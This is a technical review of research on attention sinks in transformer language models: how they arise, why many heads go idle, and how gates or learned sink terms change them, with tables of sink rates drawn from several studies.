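Yang and Song looked for earlier signs of a sink in the singular values of all the tokens' vectors taken together, which describe how the variation among the vectors is spread across directions. To rule out an effect of depth, they compared prompts at the same layer of the same model. Adding singular values to measures of current attention raised the ranking score for predicting whether a sink would form in the next layer from 0.857 to 0.913, out of a maximum of 1. In stricter comparisons, the signal was clearest two to three layers before the sink. It varied between sets of prompts, and for 372 new Qwen3 prompts the estimate two layers ahead was not clearly different from zero.

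Changing the singular values directly, after a layer had computed its attention, altered the sinks in later layers more than random changes of the same size did. The targeted change weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS. The state that precedes a sink therefore involves more than one large activation, and it differs between models.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to the first layer's feed-forward block, the key projection and a learned query bias. Each head adds its bias, a fixed vector, to every query. The feed-forward block processes the position encoding so that the first token's key matches this bias, which raises the first token's attention score whatever the rest of the query contains.

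Training models with different kinds of normalisation gives the clearest evidence that a sink can form without a massive activation. Sun and colleagues compared four versions of their 7-billion-parameter model:

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RMSNorm before each block (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| RMSNorm before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
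| RMSNorm after each block and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately into a limited range, so a large value in one channel cannot shrink the others. This removes the step that produced a nearly constant vector in the earlier example. The first token still remained a stable target for attention, and the model with DynamicTanh had the highest sink rate of the four. The two versions with an extra RMSNorm after each block limit how much a block can add to the residual stream. They had much smaller activations than the baseline but almost the same sink rate.

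Sinks do not require a particular feed-forward design. Replacing SwiGLU with an older design based on the GELU function gave activations of up to 3,369 and a sink rate of 69.3%. When attention layers replaced all the feed-forward blocks, the largest activation was only 637 and built up gradually over several layers, but the sink rate was 73.9%. LLaMA3 8B depends on its early feed-forward block because it happened to learn that solution, and a model without such blocks can learn another way to create a sink.

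A larger activation also does not mean more sinks. Without weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, the largest activation reached 12,275, but the sink rate fell to 33.8%. Doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens raised the sink rate to 63.3%, while the largest activation fell to 1,848. Normalisation may explain why size matters so little. In the made-up example, increasing the large value from 2,000 to 4,000 changes its normalised value only from 63.97 to 63.99.

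Li and colleagues obtained a different result by normalising at another point. In models with 152 million parameters, they applied RMSNorm to each head's output before the output matrix, to even out the variance between positions. This reduced the first token's extreme values and largely suppressed the sink, which they attribute to the more even variance. Another possible explanation is that the sink stopped being useful. RMSNorm scales a short head output up to a standard length, so a head can no longer write almost nothing by attending to a token with a short value vector.

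### Which layers acquire sinks first in training?

During training, sinks can appear in several middle and later layers at once, rather than spreading upwards from the first layer. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined saved versions of three 16-layer models (layers numbered 0 to 15). In Pythia 1B, the first sinks appeared about 2.1% of the way through training, in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14, and layers 0 to 3 never developed any. In OLMoE, the first sinks appeared after about 0.39% of training, in layers 7 to 10 and 12 to 13, while layer 2 had none until almost halfway through.

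The study concludes that sinks form first in the middle of the network and spread outwards. OLMo 1B is a weaker example of this pattern because its first sink appeared in layer 4, after about 0.33% of training. The study counts a head as a sink head if its selectivity for the first token is at least 30-fold, so its counts can't be compared directly with sink rates at the 0.3 threshold.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) provides similar evidence from a second training run, which used the Pythia 410M architecture. It found that attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and late layers. By the end of training, the first token's residual stream vector was unusually large in the same layers.

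This order is compatible with a mechanism that starts in an early feed-forward block, because a massive activation reaches every layer after the block that creates it and none before. Once training has produced such a block at layer 4 or 5, for example, all the layers above it can develop sinks together, while the lowest layers have no such key to match. The simultaneous appearance of sinks in eight layers of Pythia 1B is consistent with a shared cause, although the sinks could have formed one after another between saved versions. A direct test would have to record when the massive activation appears during training, as well as when the attention pattern does.

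Yang and Song observed hidden-state changes in layers before those where sinks appear. Because they studied fully trained models, these changes show the order in which a sink develops during a single pass through the network. The order in training could be different, so their observations cannot settle the question.

The quality of training also affects how many sinks form. Gu and colleagues found that sinks emerge only after effective training on enough data, and that they are less obvious with small learning rates. Sun and colleagues likewise measured a sink rate of 46.0% at their baseline learning rate and 18.6% at a quarter of that rate. The model trained at the lower learning rate also predicted text less well.

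### Why do some heads use the sink and others not?

In a model with the full life cycle, every layer between the amplifying block and the cancelling block receives nearly the same first-token vector. The heads in these layers can all compute a fixed key from this vector, so no middle layer has to create its own sink. This explains how sinks can appear in many consecutive layers after an early jump.

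All the heads in a layer receive the same first-token vector, but whether a head attends to it depends on that head's own query and key matrices. In layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues found that almost every token had a positive score for attending to the first token in heads where the sink's key lined up with the main direction of the query matrix. Scores were less consistently positive in heads without this alignment.

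Each head learns these matrices during training, so a head with useful information to retrieve could learn queries that favour other tokens. The massive activation therefore explains why a sink is available throughout the middle layers, but something else must cause such a large share of heads to attend to it.

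## Why would deeper layers leave more heads idle?

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why so many heads attend to a sink. Sinks may keep repeated attention from blurring tokens together. Late layers may have little information left to gather, or the residual stream may have grown so large that their outputs hardly change it. Many heads may do specialised work that most texts don't need. Protection against blurring mainly predicts more sinks in models with more layers, while the explanations based on late layers and the residual stream predict more idle heads towards the end of a single model. None of the four predicts the shift of attention away from the first token that some models seem to show in their last layers.

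### Protection against over-mixing

Each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and averages usually differ from one another less than the vectors that went into them. Over many layers, repeated averaging can erase the distinctions between tokens, a problem called over-mixing. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that models learn sinks as a defence against over-mixing.

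The extreme case is rank collapse, in which the vectors of all $n$ tokens end up close to their average after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert V^{(L)} - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top V^{(L)} \right\rVert_F < \Delta$$

The matrix $V^{(L)}$ has one row per token. In the second term, every row is the average of those rows, and $\Delta$ is a small number. The distance on the left shrinks exponentially with depth in a stack of attention layers with no residual connections or nonlinear functions.

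For example, suppose a sequence has two tokens, and in every layer the second gives 0.3 of its attention to the first and 0.7 to itself. Each layer shrinks the difference between their vectors to 0.7 of its previous size, so less than 3% remains after ten layers. With a residual connection, which adds each layer's output to the existing vector, about 20% of the difference remains after ten layers, relative to the length of the vectors. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) also describes residual connections as slowing the loss of distinctions between tokens, because they add each token's own vector back after every round of mixing.

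Long texts cause a related problem. If a text ends with the same token twice, the vectors of the two copies can become almost identical as the text before them gets longer. Barbero and colleagues therefore expected sinks to be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

Their main theoretical result limits how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can alter token $j$ after $L$ layers:

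$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{k} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\, \bar\alpha^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1},k_{L-2}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

The sum covers every path $k$ that information can take from $i$ to $j$, with one step per layer. Each factor $\bar\alpha$ is the attention along one step, summed over all $H$ heads, plus $1/H$ if the step stays at the same token. $C$ is the largest factor by which any layer can amplify a change. Because the first token attends only to itself, no path from a later token can pass through it. Attention to the first token therefore leaves less weight for every path that carries a change.

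A small example shows how this depends on depth. Take a model with one head per layer and three tokens, the first of which is the sink. The other two tokens each give the sink a share $b$ of their attention. The second token gives the rest to itself, and the third splits the rest equally between the second token and itself. The sum over paths from the second token to the third is then

$$(2-b)^L - \left(\frac{3-b}{2}\right)^L$$

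With two layers, the sum is 1.75 with no attention to the sink and 0.11 if $b$ is 0.9, a sixteenfold reduction. With ten layers, it falls from 966 to 0.96, a thousandfold reduction. The same amount of attention to the sink gives much more protection in the deeper model.

It makes no difference here which layers use the sink. If five of the ten do, the sum is 41.8 whether they are the first five or the last five. Order can matter in real models, where attention patterns are less regular, but the bound concerns the number of layers in a model and does not systematically favour later ones.

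The argument can be adapted to later layers. Lee extends a related bound for graph neural networks to apply between any two layers. A disturbance that arises mid-network passes only through the layers after it, so a late sink can dampen disturbances from more places than an early one can. The effect is probably modest, because the earliest disturbances have the most layers to grow in, and sinks in any of those layers reduce them.

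The bound treats attention weights as fixed, although changing a token can change where heads attend. It is also only an upper limit, so it can fall without any change in the actual sensitivity. Low sensitivity is not always desirable either. Lee describes the opposite failure, over-squashing, in which a distant token loses its influence because too much other information competes with it. A sink that reduces over-mixing could worsen over-squashing, so we cannot use the bound to determine how many sinks would be best.

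### Tests of the over-mixing explanation

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how much the change spread through the model's representations. It spread much more when they removed the BOS token. The attention maps also became smoother, as the theory predicts.

But removing the BOS token may damage the model. In the paper's small models, which were trained with the BOS token always in first position, removing it cut the sink rate from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma 7B depends on the BOS token in the same way, its greater sensitivity without the token could be a symptom of general failure. A fairer comparison would use two models that predict text equally well, one with sinks and one trained to work without them.

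They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying the length of the training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks. The sink rate rose with text length and then levelled off, although the models reached similar validation losses. These runs support the prediction about long texts, but they don't test the prediction about depth because they all used the same number of layers.

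For model size, Barbero and colleagues compared three Llama 3.1 models on 170 prompts, counting a head as a sink head only if its sink score exceeded 0.8. The last column of the table follows from their figures:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Sink rate at 0.8 | Heads per layer below 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 45.97% | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73.49% | 17.0 |
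| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78.29% | 27.8 |

Nearly 80% of heads in the largest model are strong sinks, though not necessarily idle. This fits the prediction, but the number of heads per layer doubles from each model to the next, and width and total size grow too. The average number of heads per layer below the threshold hardly changes between the 8B and 70B models, so the 70B model's higher rate corresponds almost exactly to its 32 extra heads per layer, and depth may have contributed nothing to the increase. The sensitivity bound also grows with the number of heads, so the result is compatible with the over-mixing explanation, but the comparison is then evidence about model size rather than depth.

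The choice of threshold matters here too. At 0.8, the sink rate of Llama 3.1 8B is about half the 99% that Gu and colleagues measured for the closely related LLaMA3-8B at 0.3. Many heads probably give the first token a substantial share of their attention, but not nearly all of it. This may also explain why Barbero and colleagues found the middle layers of the Llama 3.1 models much more active than the rest, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a plateau of sinks there. A head that gives the first token half of its attention counts as a sink at 0.3 but as active at 0.8. Either way, the share of strong sinks in Llama 3.1 does not rise steadily from the first layer to the last.

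### Late layers with little left to gather

Sok and colleagues suggest that representations stabilise in the deeper layers. Once the model's interpretation of a text is stable, further information from other tokens changes little. More and more heads then have nothing useful to retrieve, so they attend to the BOS token, which carries no meaning of its own.

This predicts more idle heads in later layers and in deeper models. If a text took 20 layers to interpret, a 32-layer model would have 12 layers to spare and an 80-layer model would have 60. The prediction for deeper models assumes they don't spread the same work over more layers.

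One way to measure stabilisation is the Block Influence score, which Sok and colleagues take from ShortGPT, a method for removing whole layers. For layer $i$, it is

$$\text{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_i^\top x_{i+1}}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_{i+1}\rVert}\right]$$

where $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$ are a token's residual stream vectors before and after the layer. A score near zero means that the layer hardly changes the vector's direction. However, this could be a result of idle heads as easily as a cause, since a layer whose heads write almost nothing will leave the vector as it was.

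The evidence for the hypothesis is a correlation. Sok and colleagues found that removing single heads from the deeper layers, where average sink scores were highest, made little difference to MMLU accuracy. They acknowledge that they do not formally derive why sink heads concentrate there. Sink scores are also raised in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which must have another cause, because the model can hardly have finished interpreting the text by then.

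Comparing tokens within the same text would be more informative, because the model and layer can be held fixed. Some tokens are easy to interpret and should stabilise early, while others depend on distant context. If stabilisation makes heads idle, a given late layer should have more idle heads at the tokens that stabilised early.

### The growing residual stream

Most current language models are pre-norm transformers, which normalise the input to each block but add the block's output to the unnormalised residual stream. As these outputs accumulate, the stream's norm tends to grow, so an output of a given norm changes the stream's direction less.

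*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation. Suppose that every layer adds an independent random vector $h_l$ of length 1. The expected squared length of the stream after $L$ layers is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \sum_{l=1}^{L} h_l \right\rVert^2\right] = L$$

so its typical length is $\sqrt{L}$. The next layer would have to write a vector of about that length to overwrite what is already there. If it keeps writing vectors of length 1 at right angles to the stream, it turns the stream by 45 degrees after one earlier layer, by 10 degrees after 32 and by about 5 degrees after 126.

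The loss of influence in deep layers is often called the curse of depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) restates the argument in terms of derivatives. For a layer with input $x$ and output $y$, the derivative is roughly

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} \approx I + \frac{1}{\sigma_x} J$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the stream's values and $J$ describes how the block responds to its normalised input. If $\sigma_x$ grows while $J$ stays about the same, the derivative approaches the identity matrix $I$, and the layer passes on its input almost unchanged. In controlled experiments, models with more layers had greater variance at the last layer and used their layers less effectively. The growing stream therefore predicts weaker contributions both from later layers and in deeper models.

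The prediction fails if later blocks add vectors that grow in proportion to the residual stream. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the stream's length grows roughly exponentially with depth in several models. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, it gives a mean length of 9.26 at layer 0 and 941.86 at layer 31. The released model has only 16 layers, so the model name, the layer number or both must be wrong, but the figures still illustrate a problem for the argument. Independent additions of equal length would make the stream about 5.7 times longer over 32 layers, whereas the reported length grows about 100-fold, or about 16% per layer. If each layer's addition were at right angles to the stream, it would have to be about 59% as long as the stream at every layer to produce that growth.

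Exponential growth alone therefore does not show that late layers have little influence. The argument would be stronger if the layers' additions pointed along the residual stream, because they would then lengthen it without changing its direction. The useful measurement is the size of the part of each addition perpendicular to the stream, divided by the stream's length.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that weight decay discourages the large weights that late layers would need to keep pace. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests a way around this, since the learned multipliers in each block's normalisation step can grow instead. How much late layers weaken could therefore depend on details of training.

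Even if the outputs of late layers become relatively weak, this doesn't explain why heads attend to the first token. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that pre-norm blocks depend far more on the direction of the residual stream than on its scale. A late head receives a normalised input, so it could attend to relevant words in the usual way and still write a vector too short to matter. Such a head would be dormant without being a sink head. Explaining sinks also requires showing that training favours attention to the first token when a head's output has little effect.

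Attempts to limit the growth in variance have had mixed results. LayerNorm-Scaling divides the normalised input to layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$, so the input to layer 25 is a fifth of its usual size. This limits the growth and is supposed to make later layers contribute more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found instead that the scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers, and that interventions on later layers had smaller effects than in an ordinary model. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training used their depth more. Limiting the growth is therefore not enough to make late layers active, and the training procedure also affects how much they are used.

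In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a new design for very deep models, ordinary pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512. Three other designs failed or began to degrade earlier, including LayerNorm-Scaling, which got worse beyond 96 layers. The 512-layer results come from a single run per design, and all the models in these comparisons used the same peak learning rate. The pre-norm models were still improving at depths greater than the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B, so a high sink rate in a model of that size doesn't imply that its last layers are useless.

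### Heads that most texts don't need

A head may also be idle because it handles a situation that rarely occurs. A larger model has room for more such heads, each with a narrower function, so a smaller share of its heads would be active on any one text. This could explain why the 70B Llama model has about as many heads below the 0.8 threshold in each layer as the 8B model, despite having twice as many heads per layer. The 405B model has more of these heads, but their number grows more slowly than the total.

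Specialisation would leave more heads idle in later layers only if the heads there responded to rarer patterns. That is plausible if later layers process more complex features, but specialised heads also occur early. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the BOS token unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

Sun and colleagues propose that sinks specialise heads in a different way, by helping them predict from nearby text. They observed that, apart from the sink, these heads attend mostly to tokens close to the current one. A sink can stop a head from averaging distant tokens when nothing nearby is relevant, but it cannot create the preference for nearby tokens, because softmax leaves the ratio of attention between any two other tokens unchanged.

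To test this, they trained further versions of their 7-billion-parameter model, varying the positions at which the training loss counted. Some models learned from predictions at every position, while others learned only from predictions with at least 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of text:

| Positions counted in training | Perplexity | Sink rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1–256 | 12.4 | 42.1% |
| 1–1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% |
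| 1–4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% |
| 1,024–5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% |
| 2,048–4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% |
| 2,048–6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% |

The maximum context length made little difference to the sink rate as long as training included short contexts. Without them, the sink rate collapsed, even when the model predicted text as well as before. This is hard to reconcile with over-mixing as the main cause, because models that learn only from long contexts should need the most protection from it. However, training never penalised poor predictions at the early positions, so an average that includes them could misrepresent how heads behave at later positions. Sink scores from the later positions alone would settle whether it does.

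The results also seem to conflict with the runs by Barbero and colleagues, in which models trained on 128-token texts developed almost no sinks. The models in those runs were much smaller and were trained on 5 billion tokens rather than 100 billion. Sinks accumulated during training and developed faster with longer contexts, so part of the difference may be that the short-context models developed sinks more slowly and might have formed them with more training.

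Head dimension has a clearer effect. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the sink rate rose gradually between 8 and 128 dimensions, reaching 9.8% at 16 dimensions, 27.9% at 32 and 37.7% at 64. Perplexity improved from 11.3 to 10.1 over the same range, so better training may account for some of the rise. Increasing the number of 128-dimensional heads per layer from 8 to 32 raised the sink rate less, from 37.1% to 46.0%. These results show what allows a head to form a sink, but they cannot explain differences between the layers of a model whose heads all have the same dimension.

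### What would separate the explanations?

The shift towards nearby tokens in late layers counts most against the explanations based on stabilised representations and the growing residual stream. If late layers had less and less to gather, or less and less influence, idle heads should be most common at the very end. The over-mixing explanation doesn't predict the shift either, since sinks in the last layers would still limit what passes between tokens. Specialisation fits the shift, because the final layers might need local information to choose the next word, but it would also fit the opposite pattern. In some models, the cause may simply be that a late block cancels the massive activation, so heads in the remaining layers lose their usual sink.

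The early jump in attention to the first token probably shows where the sink becomes available, so it does little to explain why heads use the sink. The differences between layers after the jump are more informative.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers could train models with 12, 24, 48 and 96 layers, keeping the width, number of heads per layer, head dimension and training data the same. They would run each model on the same texts and measure one layer, say layer 10, for its sink rate and the length of its head outputs relative to the residual stream. If sinks protect against over-mixing, layer 10 should have stronger sinks in deeper models, because every layer adds to the total mixing. If representations settle after a certain number of layers, layer 10 should be much the same in every model, and the added layers should contain the idle heads.

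A growing residual stream would also leave layer 10 much the same, since only the layers below it affect the stream's length there. A second set of models could therefore rescale the stream to a fixed length after every layer. This should remove the late decline in influence if growth causes it, but not if late layers have nothing left to gather. If heads are idle because they are specialised, neither change should matter much, and the sink rate should depend more on the number of heads per layer and the kind of text.

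## What happens when a head has another way to do nothing?

Softmax forces a head to attend somewhere even when it has nothing to retrieve. If this is why sinks exist, they should disappear once heads have another way to write nothing. Gates on head outputs do remove most sinks in transformers if each head has its own gate and the gate responds to the current input. An extra term inside the softmax has worked less reliably.

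### Three changes to attention

The simplest change adds a constant to the softmax denominator. Evan Miller proposed it in a 2023 essay, *Attention Is Off By One*:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{1 + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}}}$$

Unlike with ordinary softmax, a head can now lower all its scores together until its weights add up to almost zero. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use a learned number $b_h$ for each head instead of a constant:

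$$A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}}}$$

The added term acts like an extra token with a fixed score of $b_h$ and a value vector of zero. In Miller's version, $b_h = 0$.

With either formula, a head needs lower scores to switch off in a longer text. When $b_h = 0$, a head can limit the real tokens to 5% of its attention in total by lowering every score to about −5.2 if there are 10 tokens, or about −9.9 if there are 1,000. Learning $b_h = 5$ would raise both limits by 5.

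A gate avoids this problem because it acts on the head's output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, placed one just before the output matrix:

$$o_i' = \sigma(W_g x_i) \odot \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j} v_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalised residual stream vector at the attending position $i$, $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$, and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A per-head gate multiplies the head's whole output by a single number, while a per-channel gate has a separate number for each channel. The attention weights still sum to one, but a gate near zero removes almost all of the output it multiplies.

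### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax attention cannot solve a certain simple task without a sink. Each text starts with a BOS token and contains one trigger token at a random position $j$. The other tokens carry random content, as does the trigger. The model must output zero everywhere except at the trigger, where it must output the average of all the tokens so far, leaving out the BOS token:

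$$y_j = \frac{1}{j-1} \sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k$$

The task imitates heads such as Gemma 7B's apostrophe head. Ran-Milo showed that in a model with one layer and one head, as the worst-case error approaches zero, attention to the BOS token must approach one at every position except the trigger.

The proof is by contradiction. Let $V$ be the head's value and output matrices combined, so that token $x_j$ contributes $\alpha_{i,j} V x_j$ at position $i$. Suppose a nearly perfect head gives some content tokens a fixed share of its attention at positions where it should output zero. Ran-Milo reduces the problem to shorter texts to show that these contributions cannot cancel out. Each must be close to zero, so $V$ must map those tokens almost to zero.

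Because the content is random and continuous, these tokens include two, $z$ and $z'$, that differ clearly in one content coordinate and agree in all the others. Now put each into a three-token text, between the BOS token and a trigger $t$. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by $(z - z')/2$, while the head's output for the text with $z$ is

$$\alpha_{3,1} V x_{\text{BOS}} + \alpha_{3,2} V z + \alpha_{3,3} V t$$

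The BOS term is close to zero, because the BOS token attends only to itself at the first position, where the output must be zero. The terms with $z$ and $z'$ are also close to zero, so the head's two outputs can differ only along the direction of $Vt$. Since the tokens have at least two content coordinates, Ran-Milo can choose $z$ and $z'$ so that the correct outputs also differ in another direction. The head must then get at least one output wrong, which contradicts the assumption that it was nearly perfect.

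ReLU attention replaces each negative score with zero and does not force the weights to sum to one. Ran-Milo divides the scores by the number of tokens so far, excluding the BOS token, and proves that a single layer can then solve the task exactly with no attention to the BOS token. In one solution, the trigger gives every token except BOS a score of 1, and all other scores are zero. Each of those tokens then gets a weight of $1/(j-1)$ at the trigger, which produces the required average, and the output everywhere else is zero. In Ran-Milo's experiments, softmax models trained on this task developed strong sinks and ReLU models did not, including versions with two layers of two heads.

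For softmax models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions. A 32-layer model could satisfy this with a single sink, so the theorem cannot explain a sink rate of 99% or a change in the rate with depth. The models in the proof also have no residual connections or feed-forward blocks.

The argument extends to other attention rules if the weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount and adding a token never increases another token's weight. Miller's constant and the learned term in GPT-OSS fail the first condition, because the total weight on real tokens can get arbitrarily close to zero. A model with either change could therefore solve the task without a first-token sink, although training might not find that solution.

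### Which gates remove sinks?

Qiu and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Without a gate, 46.7% of attention went to the first token on average, and 83% in layer 21. They then compared several kinds of gate:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Per channel | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
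| Per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Per channel, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The gate that never falls below 0.5 gives the best evidence that a head needs to be able to switch off. It adds the same parameters as the ordinary per-channel gate and also improves perplexity. But it can at most halve a head's output, and nearly all the attention to the first token remained. A gate on the value vectors can close, but it depends on the token that supplies the information, so it cannot vary with whether that information is useful at the current position.

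Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the drop in perplexity to the nonlinear step that a gate adds between the value and output matrices. Applying RMSNorm to each head's output also adds such a step, and it lowered perplexity to 5.847 without a gate. The drop in perplexity with gating therefore does not show that sinks had been harming the model.

Sun and colleagues repeated the test in their 7-billion-parameter models, where the sink rate without a gate was 46.0%. The sink rates with different gates were:

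| What the gate depends on | One per channel | One per head | One for all heads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current residual stream vector | 4.5% | 6.4% | 31.2% |
| Nothing (a learned constant) | 42.2% | 41.3% | 44.3% |

A gate based only on a token's position left the rate at 41.1%. One based on the token's original embedding reduced it to 31.1%, so a static signal can help somewhat, but far less than the current residual stream vector does. Perplexity was between 10.0 and 10.2 with all of these gates and 10.1 without one. Sun and colleagues conclude that an ordinary sink serves as an implicit gate.

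These experiments support the softmax explanation, but softmax alone is not enough to produce many sinks. Sun and colleagues' models with very small heads used ordinary softmax but formed few sinks, as did their models trained only on long contexts.

Removing sinks also seems to make a model easier to extend to longer texts. Qiu and colleagues trained gated and ungated models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a set of long-context tests, and the ungated one scored 79.5. The team then extended both models to 128,000 tokens by adjusting the position encoding, and the gated model scored 58.8 while the ungated one scored 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ungated model relied on sinks to control its attention, and that the sinks could not adapt to the new position encoding without further training.

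### Learned sinks leave some first-token sinks in place

In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-OSS-style learned sink in a 16-layer model with about 10 billion parameters. The learned sink absorbed most of the sink attention in some heads, but other heads still used the first token. Perplexity did not improve consistently, so they left the learned sink out of their final design.

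A likely reason for the mixed result is that a head gains little by switching from one harmless target to another. The first token may also be easier to use, because a head can switch off by raising that token's score alone, whereas using the learned sink requires every real token's score to be low compared with $b_h$. The GPT-OSS models fit this account, since Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found high first-token sink rates in alternate layers.

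The learned sink also affects how researchers should measure idleness. If it takes over most of a head's attention, the head's first-token score falls even though the head still writes almost nothing. A count of idle heads in such a model should therefore include the weight on the learned term:

$$A_{i,\text{sink}} = \frac{e^{b_h}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}}}$$

Heads still tend to use a sink when they can attend to only some of the tokens. In MiniMax's sparse-attention models, each group of heads selects a small number of 128-token blocks and applies softmax to the tokens in them. Lai and colleagues did not force the models to include the first block, but heads in every layer selected it with high probability. All the sampled heads in layers 4 and 24 gave the first token a substantial share of their attention.

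### Gates in small models

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) tests models with about one million parameters on texts of at most 768 tokens, so it does not yet answer the question for million-token contexts. The researchers plan to test Kimi K3, a 93-layer model, at up to a million tokens. Only 24 of those layers use softmax attention, with gates on their output, so the average attention to the first token will describe about a quarter of the network.

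In the small models, average attention to the first token was 31.6% without a per-channel gate and 26.1% with one. But the three training runs without a gate ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so Rizwan and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. After 1,500 training steps, the average gate value was 0.686, far above the 0.116 that Qiu and colleagues measured. The gates had not learned to close, so the experiment could not test the effect of closed gates.

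Changing the training objective had a much larger effect. The task was to find a value hidden earlier in the text. Average attention to the first token was 4.9% when training rewarded only the final answer, and 31.6% when it also rewarded predicting the next token at every position. Accuracy was about the same (33.3% and 32.0%). Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the objective creates the sink, because heads must avoid harmful output at many positions where they have nothing useful to read.

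The result fits that account, but training on one position per text also gives the model much less to learn from, and Gu and colleagues found that sinks need effective training. The similar accuracy doesn't rule out weaker training as the explanation, since picking one of the four values in the text at random would score 25%.

### First-token attraction in Mamba

Mamba has no softmax, but *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* reports a similar concentration on the first token in Falcon-Mamba-7B. Mamba's calculation can be rewritten as a weighted sum over earlier tokens. In a given channel, the coefficient of token $j$ at position $l$ is

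$$c_{l,j} = (x_l^\top S x_j)\, \Delta(x_j)\, \exp\Big(-a \sum_{k=j+1}^{l} \Delta(x_k)\Big)$$

where $S$ is a learned matrix, $a$ is a positive number and $\Delta(x)$ is a positive step size computed from each token. The researchers sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer and used a threshold of 0.3. The sink score of the first token rose with depth and was highest in the final layers, unlike the early jump and long plateau in many transformers. However, the coefficients can be negative and have no fixed total, so 0.3 does not mean the same as it does for softmax weights.

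The paper's explanation is that the first token attracts the others. In a simplified model that treats depth as continuous, the vectors of later tokens converge exponentially to the first token's direction or its opposite. This convergence would be extreme over-mixing, and it doesn't explain the measured coefficients by itself. If all the vectors were identical, every token would have the same dot product and step size, so the exponential factor would give the first token the smallest coefficient.

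Some channels may also ignore most later tokens. Suppose the first token has a step size of 1, the next 100 tokens each have a step size of 0.01, $a$ is 1 and all the dot products are equal. The first token then accounts for about 37% of the total coefficient at the last position. A small step size limits what a new token adds and preserves what the channel already holds, so the first token can dominate even though the coefficients don't have to sum to one.

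If the finding holds, a model can concentrate on its first token without softmax. Gates may not always prevent this concentration, since state-space models, the family that includes Mamba, already use them, as Qiu and colleagues note. But the finding does not contradict the transformer experiments, where changing only the gate removed most sinks. Causal order may make the first token special in both architectures, while softmax is an additional reason that transformer heads use it.

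The evidence from Mamba is also limited to one large model. It conflicts with Ran-Milo's statement, based on earlier work, that sinks do not appear in Mamba-based models. The coefficients do not show whether the channels that concentrate on the first token contribute little to the output.

### Do gates close more often in later layers?

Removing attention sinks does not necessarily make idle heads active. In Qiu and colleagues' model with per-channel gates, little attention went to the first token, but most gate values were close to zero. The gates had probably taken over some of the sinks' role in keeping heads idle.

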